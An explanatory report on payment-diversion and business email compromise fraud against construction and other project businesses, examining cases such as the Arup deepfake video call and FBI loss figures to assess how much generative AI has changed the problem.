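# Generative AI and payment-diversion fraud in construction, engineering and other project-based industries

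## How payment-diversion fraud works and why project businesses are exposed

Payment-diversion fraud means deceiving a payer into sending money to an account that a criminal controls. Often the payer does owe the money, but to someone else.

In June 2023 a church in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was partway through a $7 million renovation of its campus. Hackers had broken into the project architect's mailbox. The church then began receiving emails that appeared to be from the general contractor, with new bank details for a payment. The sender's domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) differed slightly from the contractor's. The church wired more than $466,000 to a shell company run by a Pennsylvania accountant, who moved stolen money through other accounts to two cryptocurrency exchanges. *Pennsylvania Woman Sentenced to Federal Prison for Role in Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for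 the Northern District of Iowa, lists four other victims of the same scheme, including a homebuilder in Montana and a commercial contractor in Pennsylvania.

### Invoice fraud, executive impersonation and the FBI's label

The Cedar Rapids case was invoice fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and sends a false invoice or new bank details. In executive impersonation, the criminal poses as a senior manager and orders a payment, often a secret one. Invoice fraud can exploit a debt that already exists, whereas a criminal posing as an executive has to invent a reason for the payment. Britain's National Crime Agency attributed 85% of payment-diversion losses in September 2025 to invoice fraud, though that figure covers only one month.

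The FBI counts both forms under business email compromise (BEC), a category with just over $3 billion in reported losses for 2025. The name is now too narrow, because the definition in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers "other forms of communication such as phone numbers and virtual meeting applications" as well as email.

Business email compromise (BEC) overlaps with payment diversion, but some BEC schemes don't divert a payment. The Better Business Bureau's list of the variants that the FBI recognises includes requests for employees' tax records, and the FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* describes criminals who impersonate a company to obtain goods. The FBI also classes as BEC a 2025 theft from the City of Portland that was carried out through a payment system. An impostor posing as a contractor's employee got into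 the system and changed the contractor's bank account there, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, in *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025). Wassermann, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks*, criticise the literature for disagreeing on what BEC is. Two sets of BEC figures may therefore count different things.

### The six steps

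Criminologists sometimes describe a crime as a script, a sequence of actions and the conditions each one needs. Cisco Talos' *Describing attacks with crime script analysis* applies this method to business email compromise (BEC) to find where defenders can interrupt the sequence. Payment diversion can be described in six steps: choosing a target, learning about it, gaining access or imitating a sender, making the request, passing verification, and cashing out.

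Fraudsters can find targets by subscribing to a construction-data service. Oludayo Adeagbo and his partners, who posed as American contractors, used one to buy the names of the owners and contractors and the contract amounts for dozens of projects. ENR's *Scammer Who Posed as Contractors Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* adds that their victims were typically public bodies such as universities and local governments. These bodies have large building programmes and publish a good deal about them.

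To learn about a target, offenders find out who sends the invoices, who pays them, how much is due and when. Some of this is public. The law firm PilieroMazza's *The Trust Trap* gives the example of a government subcontractor whose role is public and whose billing clerk can be found on LinkedIn. The rest is in mailboxes. The criminologist Suleman Lazarus interviewed an alleged leader of a BEC group at length and studied tapped phone records from the case. He reports in LSE's *How do the cybercriminals behind business email compromise fraud operate?* (2025) that offenders who get into an account often watch before they act, to work out who deals with whom and how people in the organisation write. That is largely one defendant's account, but police describe much the same thing. The Australian Federal Police's *Criminals target construction sector with Business Email Compromise scams* says that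 intruders set up hidden mailbox rules that forward or delete any message containing words such as "invoice" or "payment", and that the malware they use can stay active for weeks or months.

Some frauds take more research than others. A criminal can send a fabricated invoice with very little research and hope that someone pays it. Faking a convincing order from a chief executive takes more, because the recipient knows the supposed sender.

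The third step, gaining access or imitating a sender, often comes before the second, because criminals learn what they need by reading a mailbox. They can also imitate a sender without breaking into any system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2021) describes criminals registering domains that resemble a builder's, typically by swapping letters or adding characters. Adeagbo added "inc" to the domain of Rodgers Builders, a contractor working for Appalachian State University in North Carolina, and wrote under the name of a real Rodgers employee. Better security on Rodgers' own mailboxes would not have prevented this. In Cedar Rapids the criminals used both methods, reading the architect's mail and imitating the contractor. A contractor can therefore secure its own systems and still have its payment stolen because another party on the project failed to secure theirs.

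The criminal does not have to ask for money. The person posing as a Rodgers employee asked the university to update the contractor's bank information. A few days later the university processed a $1.9 million payment to Rodgers, as it would have done anyway, and the money went to the new account. A Tasmanian homeowner lost A$120,000 after receiving a copy of her builder's invoice that was identical except for the payment details.

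Executive impersonation relies more on pressure, and Report Fraud's *Payment diversion fraud*, the British police guidance, lists urgency and confidentiality among the warning signs. Some groups now mix the two forms. Researchers at the security company Fortra, quoted in Channel Insider's *Fortra Warns Scripted Sparrow is Scaling Global BEC Attacks*, found one group posing as consultants and forging email chains in which the target's executives appear to have already dealt with them. The group withholds the bank details until the target replies, so people who were never going to pay don't see the receiving account.

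The fraudulent request must then survive whatever check the payer makes before sending the money. The payer may do nothing, glance at the sender's address, or reply to the email, in which case the reply goes straight to the criminal. A stronger check is a call-back, which means telephoning the supposed sender on a number the payer held before the request arrived. An older number is needed because the request may supply a false one. In *U.S. Attorney's Office Announces Sentencing of New York Man*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, describes a fraud that cost Bernalillo County, New Mexico, over $447,000. The false supplier's email included a telephone number that the fraudster controlled, so a clerk who called it to verify the change would not have reached the real supplier.

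A construction company in New South Wales paid A$41,800 on fraudulent invoices, then texted the remittance advice to the supplier's known mobile number and learned that the bank details were wrong. The police recovered all the money, but checking the bank details through that number before paying would have prevented the transfer.

Cash-out means moving stolen money from the first receiving account into a form the criminals can keep. That first account is usually a mule account, which a recruit or a shell company opens to receive the money and pass it on. Margo Williams, the accountant in the Cedar Rapids case, opened accounts at new banks as her existing banks discovered the fraud and closed her accounts. She laundered more than $800,000 and earned about $25,000. At her trial, she claimed to have acted for a famous British actor with whom she had formed a romantic relationship.

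Other account holders are victims themselves. In March 2025 the FBI traced a Missouri home buyer's $1.3 million to the account of someone caught in an overpayment scam, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later the same account turned up as the destination of the Portland money.

How long the criminals have to do all this depends on when somebody notices that the payment is missing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a diversion may go unnoticed for weeks or months, until the construction company follows up on the money it is owed.

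### Where false details can enter a progress payment

A progress payment is a periodic payment to a contractor for work completed so far. According to Building Design+Construction, the most common formula multiplies the contract price by the percentage of work completed, then subtracts retainage, a share the owner holds back until final acceptance. On a $10 million contract with 10% retainage, a contractor who has completed 40% of the work has earned $4 million, of which $3.6 million is payable. If the owner has already paid $2.7 million, the next payment is $900,000. Anyone who knows the contract price, the retainage and how much of the work is complete can come close to that figure.

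In the United States, the contractor usually applies for payment on a standard form from the American Institute of Architects (AIA). According to the AIA's *Instructions G702–1992 Application and Certificate for Payment*, the contractor enters the work completed, the retainage, the previous payments and the current request, with a continuation sheet that divides the contract sum among portions of the work. The architect reviews the forms and certifies an amount, and the owner pays based on that certificate.

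| Stage | Who acts | What they look at | Where an outsider can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Contractor | Work done, sums already received | A copied invoice or covering email with a different account |
| Certification | Architect or engineer | Quantity and value of the work | A hacked mailbox, which gives away the amount, the timing and the names |
| Approval | Owner's project and finance staff | Certificate, budget, supplier record | A request to change the supplier record, by email or through a payment system |
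| Bank transfer | Owner's finance staff and bank | Authority to pay, sometimes the payee's name | A false executive's order that skips the earlier stages |

In a well-made invoice fraud, the contractor did the work, the sum is right and the payment is due, so the project team's usual checks find nothing wrong even though the bank account is false. The architect certifies the amount and has no reason to look at the account number. That number is normally kept in the supplier record, the payer's stored entry for each payee, which is maintained by staff who have never seen the site. A careful certificate therefore gives no protection against diversion, and may even help the criminal, because the finance department sees that somebody competent has already examined the payment.

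Changing the supplier record is also worth more to a criminal than forging one invoice, because every later payment goes to the false account until the real contractor complains. The contractor keeps similar records for paying its own subcontractors and suppliers, so the same frauds are possible at every level below it.

### What exposes project businesses

In March 2026, the National Crime Agency and Britain's National Federation of Builders launched a campaign aimed at the people who pay construction invoices. The agency blamed the industry's exposure on complex supply chains, frequent high-value payments and the habit of sending payment instructions by email. Construction and manufacturing were the two sectors most affected in British reports for 2024/25. The Australian Federal Police say that many builders are small family firms that are short of time and have no dedicated finance team.

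Those are broad reasons, and some of them fit any business with suppliers. The features of project work are more specific.

A project brings together a new group of firms that breaks up when the work ends, whereas a factory may buy from the same suppliers for decades. Finance staff on projects therefore regularly enter bank details for companies they have never paid before. They have no payment history to make a strange account stand out, and perhaps no telephone number for the company that predates the project.

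Joint ventures make this worse. Two or three contractors form a new entity for one job, with its own name and bank account, and its staff may email from several parent companies' domains. An unfamiliar payee with a mismatched email address, which would be a warning sign elsewhere, can therefore be genuine. This argument rests more on how joint ventures are set up than on known cases.

The payments are large, and an outsider can predict their timing. On US federal construction contracts, Federal Acquisition Regulation clause 52.232-27 makes a progress payment due 14 days after the billing office receives a proper payment request. A criminal who has seen the request therefore knows roughly when the contractor will be paid.

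Fraudsters can get the rest of the information they need from public tenders. Governments publish who won a contract, and contractors advertise their wins. The construction-law blog Ahead of Schedule points out that services listing projects open to bids let fraudsters follow a job from tender to winner and see its price. Adeagbo's group needed little more than this. ENR's *Posing as Contractors, Nigerians Scammed Project Owners for Nearly $6M, FBI Says* describes prosecutors' allegations that the same method was used against two universities, a community college and two county governments. Public bodies can hardly stop publishing awards, so they have to stop the fraud later, when they check payment details.

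Long subcontract chains give criminals more mailboxes from which to watch a project, and the smallest firm in the chain may protect its mailbox least. The person who could confirm whether a supplier has changed banks may be on site, reading messages on a phone between other tasks. Cloete (2025), in *Navigating cyber threats in construction*, argues that the many systems and devices shared between site and office increase the risk of phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware.

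Penalties for late payment also give finance staff a reason to hurry and give criminals a legitimate-sounding threat. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government automatically pays interest when it misses the due date on a proper invoice, and private contracts often have similar terms. But at 5% a year, holding the $900,000 payment for five days to verify an account would cost only about $620. A subcontractor who cannot make payroll without the money puts more serious pressure on staff, and a criminal can imitate that too.

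Energy projects share nearly all of these features. A power station, pipeline or wind farm is a construction project, often owned by a joint venture and built on a remote site by many temporary contractors.

Shipbuilding and aerospace differ more, because yards and aircraft manufacturers work mainly from fixed premises and keep many suppliers from one programme to the next. The arguments about new payees and absent staff are therefore weaker, but both industries still have large scheduled payments. Commercial shipbuilding contracts commonly tie instalments to events such as keel laying and launch, which yards like to publicise. For US government work, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Part 32 Contract Financing* allows payments based on performance, cost or stage of completion. Public award records also expose parts of the subcontract chain, as in PilieroMazza's example.

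There is some evidence that criminals also defraud businesses in these industries. In 2025 the FBI started 655 attempts to freeze stolen money for organisations in critical infrastructure sectors, including energy and the defence industrial base. The figure includes other kinds of fraud, so it does not show how often payment diversion affects businesses such as shipyards.

### The AI tools

Generative AI is software trained on many examples to produce text, images, sound or video. Fraudsters can use it for tailored phishing, in which a deceptive message is written for one recipient using facts about that person, firm or project. The FBI describes criminals using chat generators to write official-sounding emails in the name of a company's chief executive.

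A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of that person's voice. A fraudster can use it to deliver a prepared message or hold a live telephone conversation. Within the six steps of the fraud, it can be used to make the request and to pass the check when the payer asks to speak to someone.

A deepfake is synthetic video or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Criminals can play a recorded deepfake or use the technology to alter a face during a live call. The engineering firm Arup lost money in 2024 after an employee joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

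An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as email, search and a browser to carry out a task with many steps. The user sets the goal, and the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. One such task is working through a year of contract awards to find each winner's billing contact.

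## How much is lost, and how much of it involves AI

The most widely quoted figures on payment diversion are the business email compromise (BEC) totals from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where victims of online crime file reports. These totals also include schemes that divert no payment and complaints from private individuals. In 2025, people aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the 24,768 BEC complaints and reported $568 million of the losses. The figures for this age group include complaints filed on behalf of businesses as well as personal ones.

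### BEC losses from 2018 to 2025

The 2018 and 2019 figures below come from the FBI's 2020 report, the 2020 to 2022 figures from its *2022 Internet Crime Report*, and the rest from the 2025 report. The last column shows losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1.298 billion | $63,700 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | $1.777 billion | $74,700 |
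| 2020 | 19,369 | $1.867 billion | $96,400 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | $2.396 billion | $120,100 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.742 billion | $125,600 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | $137,100 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | $129,200 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 |

Reported BEC losses grew fastest before criminals had capable language models. They more than doubled from 2018 to 2022, rising about 21% a year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. From 2022 to 2025 they rose by 11% in total, while US consumer prices rose by roughly a tenth, so losses hardly changed in real terms. Other online fraud grew much faster. BEC's share of all reported losses fell from about 44% in 2020 to 15% in 2025, mainly because investment fraud losses rose from $336 million to $8.6 billion.

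This counts against the idea that AI has transformed payment diversion, but it doesn't settle the matter. Businesses and banks may have improved their checks over the same years, and losses might have fallen if criminals had not had AI. The FBI's series has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of better checks.

The pattern of growth has also changed. Up to 2023 the number of complaints fluctuated without much of a trend, while the mean loss more than doubled. In 2025 complaints rose by about 16% and the mean loss fell by 5%. This could be because AI made each attempt cheaper, leading to more frauds against smaller victims, or because more small victims started to complain. Complaints rose for all but three of the crime types that the FBI counted in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise in BEC complaints may have had little to do with BEC itself.

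Small changes in the figures are unreliable because the counting method changed. The category in the 2020 report combined frauds on businesses with similar frauds on individuals' email accounts, and by 2022 the FBI had added phone numbers and virtual meetings to the definition. In 2022 a complaint could also fall under several crime types, but in 2025 it could fall under only one. A complaint that would have counted as both BEC and phishing in 2022 may now count only as phishing, so the table may slightly understate the rise since then.

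The mean is a poor guide to what one firm could lose. A few thefts of several million dollars raise it, the FBI publishes no median, and some complaints may involve failed attempts. The $900,000 progress payment in the earlier example is more than seven times the 2025 mean. A project business could better estimate its potential loss from its own largest scheduled payments.

These figures are best taken from the FBI's report, because secondary sources can contain errors. ScamWatchHQ, a website about scams, gives the 2024 count of 21,442 complaints as the count for 2025. The resulting mean loss of about $140,000 makes it look as if the mean rose from 2024, when in fact it fell. The website's total loss of $3 billion matches the FBI's brochure, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

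### The 135 complaints that mention AI

The FBI first counted complaints that mention AI in its 2025 report. AI was mentioned in 135 BEC complaints (about 0.5% of the BEC total), with losses of $30.3 million (about 1% of BEC losses).

The mean loss in these complaints was about $224,000, compared with $122,000 for the rest of BEC. But 135 complaints are too few to show that AI makes the thefts larger, since a single loss of about $14 million among them would account for the whole difference. Losses that large have occurred. Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and deepfake detection, puts Arup's 2024 loss at roughly $25.6 million, equal to 85% of the FBI's AI-related BEC total for all of 2025.

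The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it contains "a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has established that the criminals used AI. The label therefore depends heavily on what victims noticed or thought they noticed.

A finance clerk deceived by a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Nor can the victim tell whether an AI agent searched contract awards to choose the target, because the victim sees only the final message. The count of 135 would not include such cases, so the actual number could be higher.

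The $30 million figure isn't a safe lower bound either. A victim may mistake a skilled human impersonator for AI, or mention AI only as a guess. The FBI describes the figure as losses to "BEC scams involving AI", which is a stronger claim than its own definition supports.

Victims probably recognise AI more often in calls and videos than in emails. Someone who took a telephone order from the chief executive will later learn that the chief executive never called, and so has good reason to suspect a cloned voice, but someone who answered an email has no similar clue. The FBI's figures for other types of crime are consistent with this. About 6% of investment-fraud complaints mention AI, and those frauds often use fake videos of celebrities. The share is about 0.4% for phishing and spoofing, where much of the deception is in writing. The 135 complaints may therefore include a fair part of the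 voice and video cases but very few of the cases involving AI-written email. This is an inference from how people discover fraud, since the FBI doesn't break the count down by technique.

The FBI thinks the AI totals may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, and the FBI treats the gap as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap does not support it, because it would be just as wide if most of those frauds used no AI.

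The FBI reports 22,364 complaints mentioning AI across all crimes, but its counts for individual crime types add up to only 13,496. The other 8,868 complaints, with losses of about $95 million, are not listed under any crime type, and the FBI does not explain why in its notes. Their mean loss is under $11,000, so few of them are likely to be BEC. Even if they all were, complaints mentioning AI would account for only about 4% of BEC losses.

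Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not show how much money victims lost because of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals used chatbots in half of all BEC by value, and that they would have stolen nine-tenths of that money anyway with emails they wrote themselves. AI would then have been used in thefts of about $1.5 billion but caused only about $150 million of the losses. In Cedar Rapids, a chatbot might have improved the criminals' English, but their knowledge of the project came from the architect's mailbox.

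One criminal case suggests that the FBI's figure of $30.3 million for AI-related BEC in 2025 is too low, if the charges are true. US prosecutors allege that three men used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and stole about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). That is more than four times the FBI's figure, but the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). An even split over three years would be about $43 million a year, still above the FBI's figure, but the thefts may not have been evenly spread. Some victims may also have reported the thefts elsewhere, or reported them to the FBI without mentioning AI. The defendants were still awaiting extradition in November 2026, so no court has tested the allegations.

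### Construction in the British and Australian figures

Neither Britain's nor Australia's published totals isolate construction, although both countries' police have used them to warn the industry.

In Britain, victims of invoice fraud reported 83 cases in September 2025, with losses of £3,908,086, or about £47,000 a case. These figures cover victims of every kind, not just construction firms, although the National Crime Agency published them to launch its campaign for builders. Twelve months at that rate would total about £47 million, but with only 83 cases, one or two large thefts could make that estimate badly wrong.

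The agency does give a figure for the two most affected sectors, "construction and manufacturing (25%)". This most naturally means that the two together made up a quarter, but it could also mean a quarter each, or a quarter for manufacturing alone. The agency also doesn't say whether the percentage refers to cases or to money. Construction's share of British invoice fraud could therefore be anywhere from well under 25% to 25%.

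Construction accounts for roughly one in six British businesses, so we would expect many victims even if builders faced no higher risk than other firms. To show that their risk is higher, the agency would have to publish cases per thousand businesses in each sector, or losses as a share of the money each sector pays out.

BEC cost Australian businesses more than A$152 million in 2024, 66% more than in 2023, according to figures from the government's National Anti-Scam Centre cited in Libatique's *Australia's construction sector faces rising business email scam losses*. This total covers all industries, not just construction.

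In the same year, BEC losses reported to the FBI fell by 6%. Criminals in both countries could use the same AI tools, and many of them work across borders, so AI alone is a poor explanation for the Australian jump. The rise was about A$60 million, equivalent to sixty thefts of A$1 million each. In one case Libatique describes, a Queensland organisation lost more than A$1 million to criminals who posed as a construction company and knew a lot about the two parties' dealings.

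The evidence on construction is mainly police judgement and individual cases. Police who take reports every week may well be right that the industry suffers more than most, and the features of project work make their view more plausible, but the published numbers do not show how much more it suffers.

### Losses that nobody counts

No official source gives separate payment-diversion losses for construction, engineering, energy, shipbuilding or aerospace. The FBI could perhaps do so, since it already publishes an industry breakdown for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Contractors filed 17% of the ransomware complaints from businesses outside the critical infrastructure sectors, and engineering and architecture firms filed another 10%. Those percentages don't measure payment diversion, which uses quite different methods.

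A breakdown by the victim's industry would in any case miss much of the problem. The church in Cedar Rapids, Appalachian State University and the City of Portland all had payments meant for contractors stolen. Such a breakdown would list these thefts under religion, education and government and show no loss to construction, although in each case a contractor did not receive the money. A useful count would record what the payment was for as well as who sent it.

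Official figures also omit most failed attempts, because a clerk who deletes a false invoice or catches it with a phone call seldom tells the police. Without those cases, nobody can calculate what share of attempts succeed, so the figures cannot show whether AI has made the average attempt more convincing or has only increased the number of attempts.

CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report their losses. A contractor may fear losing a client's confidence, or may see no point in reporting a theft once the bank has returned the money. If victims reported half of all BEC losses by value, the true total for 2025 would be about $6.1 billion. If they reported a fifth, it would be about $15.2 billion. There is no measured reporting rate to show which figure is closer.

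Under-reporting affects the trend too. Reported BEC losses rose by 10% in 2025, but an increase in the reporting rate from 40% to 44% would produce the same rise with no change in crime. The share that involves AI is even more uncertain, because publicity about deepfakes makes victims more likely to mention them. If the FBI counts more AI-related complaints in 2026, that publicity may explain part of the increase.

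The FBI also does not say whether it subtracts money that banks freeze or return. Its totals are best read as reported losses, which may be more than victims finally lost.

### Claims from companies that sell protection

Businesses that sell fraud protection have tried to fill these gaps, but they have a commercial interest in the answer. Resemble AI repeats a claim from Forbes that BEC losses rose by $250 million in 2025 and that voice cloning and deepfake video calls drove the increase. The FBI's figures put the rise at $276 million. Complaints mentioning AI account for $30.3 million of the year's losses, which would explain only 11% of the rise even if there had been no such losses in 2024. The other 89% would have to come from cloned voices and faked videos that victims did not mention, or from something else, and nothing in the FBI's report favours the first explanation.

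Surveys commissioned by vendors have a different problem. When an event is rare, even a small rate of mistaken answers can produce more false reports than true ones. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 finance managers whether a deepfake has targeted their company. It has happened to 10 of them, but 5% of the others say yes by mistake, perhaps because they had an odd call on a bad line. That adds about 50 false answers to the 10 true ones. The vendor can then report that 6% of companies have faced deepfakes, six times the true rate, without anyone having lied. A larger sample would not help, because the number of mistaken answers would grow in proportion.

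The wording of the question affects the number of such mistakes. "Targeted" can mean anything from a strange voicemail to a stolen payment, and managers will say yes more often when asked whether something has "ever" happened than when asked about the past year. A good questionnaire defines "deepfake", specifies the period covered, and includes separate questions about attempts, payments, money lost and how the respondent knows that AI was involved.

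Who answers a survey matters at least as much. People who signed up for a vendor's seminar on deepfakes are more worried than most or have already had an incident. An IT manager may never hear of a false invoice that the accounts department caught. Large companies have more suppliers and receive more attempts, so a survey of mostly large companies is weak evidence about a builder with six employees. Two respondents from the same company may also report the same attack.

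A vendor's survey can be accurate even when the vendor has a commercial interest in the result. Vendors see many attempted frauds, including failed ones that are never reported to the police, and a well-designed survey could measure those better than any complaint system. But a vendor can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. A survey deserves more trust when the vendor publishes the full questionnaire, explains how it recruited respondents and includes results that don't help its sales.

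A project business can collect some of the missing numbers itself if its finance department logs every request to change a supplier's bank details, how staff checked it, and whether it was genuine. If a contractor handles 300 such requests in a year and finds three false ones, at least 1% were attempted fraud, and more if any got past its checks.

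## What case records from project industries show

Complaint totals don't show how criminals got past a victim's checks. Police briefings, court filings and company accounts sometimes do, though mostly for large thefts that succeeded. The useful details are whom the criminals imitated and through which channel, what they already knew, which check was missing or failed, how much the victim sent and how much was recovered. Few cases have all these details on the public record, and the amount recovered is most often missing.

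### Arup in Hong Kong, January 2024

Arup is a London-based engineering and design firm with about 17,000 staff. According to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*, a finance employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received what looked like a message from the group's chief financial officer in Britain about a secret transaction in mid-January 2024. The employee joined a group video conference and within a week made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

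Police described the case publicly in early February without naming the company. Everyone on the call except the employee was a fake version of a real person. Hong Kong Free Press quotes Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan as saying the scammers had found video and audio of these people on YouTube. The scammers had made the fake videos in advance, and there was no dialogue with the employee.

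The criminals used recorded video that could not respond to questions, so they had to keep anyone from asking them. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the employee recalls that the false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended it in a hurry. A police inspector told the newspaper that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates seldom interrupt them. The rest of the instructions came by instant message, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. The criminals could answer questions in these messages, and the synthetic video served mainly to make the messages believable.

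The same reply describes a second fraud of this kind. In May 2024 an employee of a multinational trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with someone posing as the finance chief, then sent almost HK$4 million. Police believe that the suspect altered public videos and played them in the meeting. The Arup employee was therefore not uniquely careless, and a recording can apparently deceive someone for half an hour.

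The criminals needed to know who Arup's finance chief was, how that person looked and sounded, and who in Hong Kong could move money. They may not have needed to read anyone's email, since an Arup spokesperson said that "none of our internal systems were compromised" (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*). They also made no known use of Arup's projects. The fraud involved no contractor, certificate or progress payment, and the same approach could have been used against a bank or a clothing company. The distance between offices probably helped the criminals more, since a finance employee in Hong Kong may rarely speak to the finance chief in London.

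Arup has not published the payment rules that applied in Hong Kong, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which check failed. In its 2023/24 annual report, Arup says the criminals used "fake voice, signatures and images", but the police accounts don't mention signatures. If the criminals forged a signature to approve the payments, Arup may have required a second person's approval but accepted a document as proof of it, which would be a different weakness from having no second approval. Holmes, a lawyer at Stewarts, suggests that some form of two-step verification of payment instructions might have prevented the loss.

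The fraud ended when the employee contacted head office, and any earlier call could also have ended it. The average transfer was about HK$13.3 million (US$1.7 million). If the transfers were of similar size, a call after the first transfer would have limited the loss to roughly a fifteenth of the final sum.

It is less clear how many people the criminals approached. According to The Standard, police said that other employees were also told to attend the meeting, and that the criminals used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff. But police also said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake. Both statements could be true if the other employees declined or joined different calls. If someone declined because the invitation looked odd, a quick warning to the finance department might have stopped the fraud.

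### What later accounts of Arup changed

Several retellings make the technology sound more advanced than the police described. ETC Journal (2025) writes of a "real-time deepfake meeting". ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* refers to Zoom calls, although the official account doesn't name a video service. Holmes instead makes the technology sound less advanced, describing a meeting of several people in which one participant used a deepfake.

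The mistaken belief that the Arup call was faked in real time matters most to people designing defences. The call used a recording, which would have failed if the employee had asked the finance chief about last week's budget meeting and waited for a reply. A firm that trains its staff on the embellished version might conclude that nothing the employee could have said on the call would have helped. But other criminals do use software that alters a face or voice live, which lets them answer questions. Asking a question is a weak test against them, and a firm that relies on the true version of the Arup case might trust it too much.

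Rob Greig, then Arup's chief information officer, told ENR that the company faced regular attacks, including invoice fraud, phishing and voice spoofing on WhatsApp as well as deepfakes.

### The money and the investigation since 2024

Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* reports that the fraud cost Arup £25 million in its 2024 accounts, about £5 million more than the £20 million or so that the stolen HK$200 million was worth. The difference may have gone on lawyers and investigators, or somebody may have confused pounds with dollars. Either way, there is no sign in the figure that Arup had recovered much when it closed those accounts.

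Arup's 2025 accounts describe the incident as resolved and contain no exceptional item for it. "Resolved" might mean only that Arup expects no further costs. A large recovery that year would probably have appeared as an exceptional gain, so the lack of such an item suggests there was no large recovery, though a confidential settlement or an insurance payment could have been recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

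Hong Kong's Secretary for Security said in June 2024 that the police were still investigating the case. No later official statement or arrest has come to light, and after almost three years the public still doesn't know who committed the fraud.

Hong Kong's counts since then give little evidence that Arup was the first of a wave. The legislator who asked for the June 2024 reply cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of that year, but the police had recorded three cases since they began counting in 2023, one of them a loan fraud using swapped faces. From January to May 2026, Hong Kong recorded 11,565 technology crimes and no deepfake-related scams (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2026). Victims may have failed to recognise some deepfakes, as with the FBI's complaints, but a theft on Arup's scale would be hard to overlook once the real finance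 chief denied having been on the call.

### Tecnimont: a similar fraud without AI

Fraudsters staged meetings with false executives before convincing deepfakes existed. Indian newspapers reported in January 2019 that the Indian arm of the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont had lost about $18.6 million a couple of months earlier. According to those reports, the Indian arm's head received emails in the name of the group's chief executive and then joined several conference calls about a secret acquisition in China. People on the calls impersonated the chief executive, other senior managers and a Swiss lawyer. The company sent the money to Hong Kong in three transfers. These press reports are weaker evidence than the police statements about Arup.

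In both frauds, the victim worked for an engineering group's subsidiary, far from head office, and believed that the group's leaders had trusted them with a secret. A group call made it seem that several senior people had already accepted the story. Adjusted for US inflation, the Tecnimont loss was about $23 million in early 2024 prices, not far below Arup's $25.6 million, so criminals evidently did not need AI to steal that much from an engineering firm.

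The older fraud, against Tecnimont, was more robust in one respect because it used live callers, who could respond if the victim asked about the acquisition or raised an objection. The criminals who targeted Arup had better pictures but couldn't hold a conversation during the meeting. Their advantage was probably that the employee could see a familiar face, or at least one that matched the photograph on the company's website.

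The comparison doesn't rule out that AI made a difference at Arup. Prakash reports that the employee was suspicious at first but set that aside, so the video may have persuaded someone whom a telephone call would not have. This is one person's experience, retold in the press, and a skilled actor might have persuaded the same employee. Experiments on how well people recognise cloned voices are better evidence on this point.

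Two successful frauds also can't show how often either method fails. Suppose a group of actors succeeds once in 50 attempts and a group using deepfakes succeeds once in ten. Newspapers would report one large theft from each, and the methods would look equally effective. The size of the loss also doesn't show what resources the criminals used. The Tecnimont fraud needed several people who could talk convincingly about a corporate acquisition, while a deepfake might let one person fill a meeting. If AI mainly saves labour, it would lead to more attempts, and comparing two individual thefts would not reveal that increase.

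Some large executive frauds still use simpler methods. *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a chief executive transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers impersonated the company's chairman on WhatsApp. That is more than Arup lost. Training aimed only at junior finance staff would not have reached the chief executive.

### Invoice fraud on building projects

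The public building cases are closer to ordinary construction business. MacEwan University in Edmonton, Canada, lost about C$11.8 million in August 2017, after staff received emails in a construction supplier's name and changed the supplier's bank details. The university found out when the real supplier asked about its money. It later said its controls on changes to bank details had been inadequate. Investigators traced most of the money to accounts in Canada and Hong Kong, and the university reportedly recovered about C$10.9 million, or 92%.

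Appalachian State University lost $1.9 million in the same way, to Oludayo Adeagbo's group. The university had a few days between the change of account and the payment to telephone Rodgers Builders and ask whether it had changed banks. A better-written email would have added little to this fraud, because the one sent had already deceived its recipient.

In these cases, the amount stolen depended on how much the payer owed rather than on how much the criminals knew about their victims. The project lists that Adeagbo's group bought probably did not include the date of the next payment, but the group did not need it because the university would eventually pay Rodgers. The criminals in Cedar Rapids could follow the church's project through the architect's email account, yet they took only about a quarter as much.

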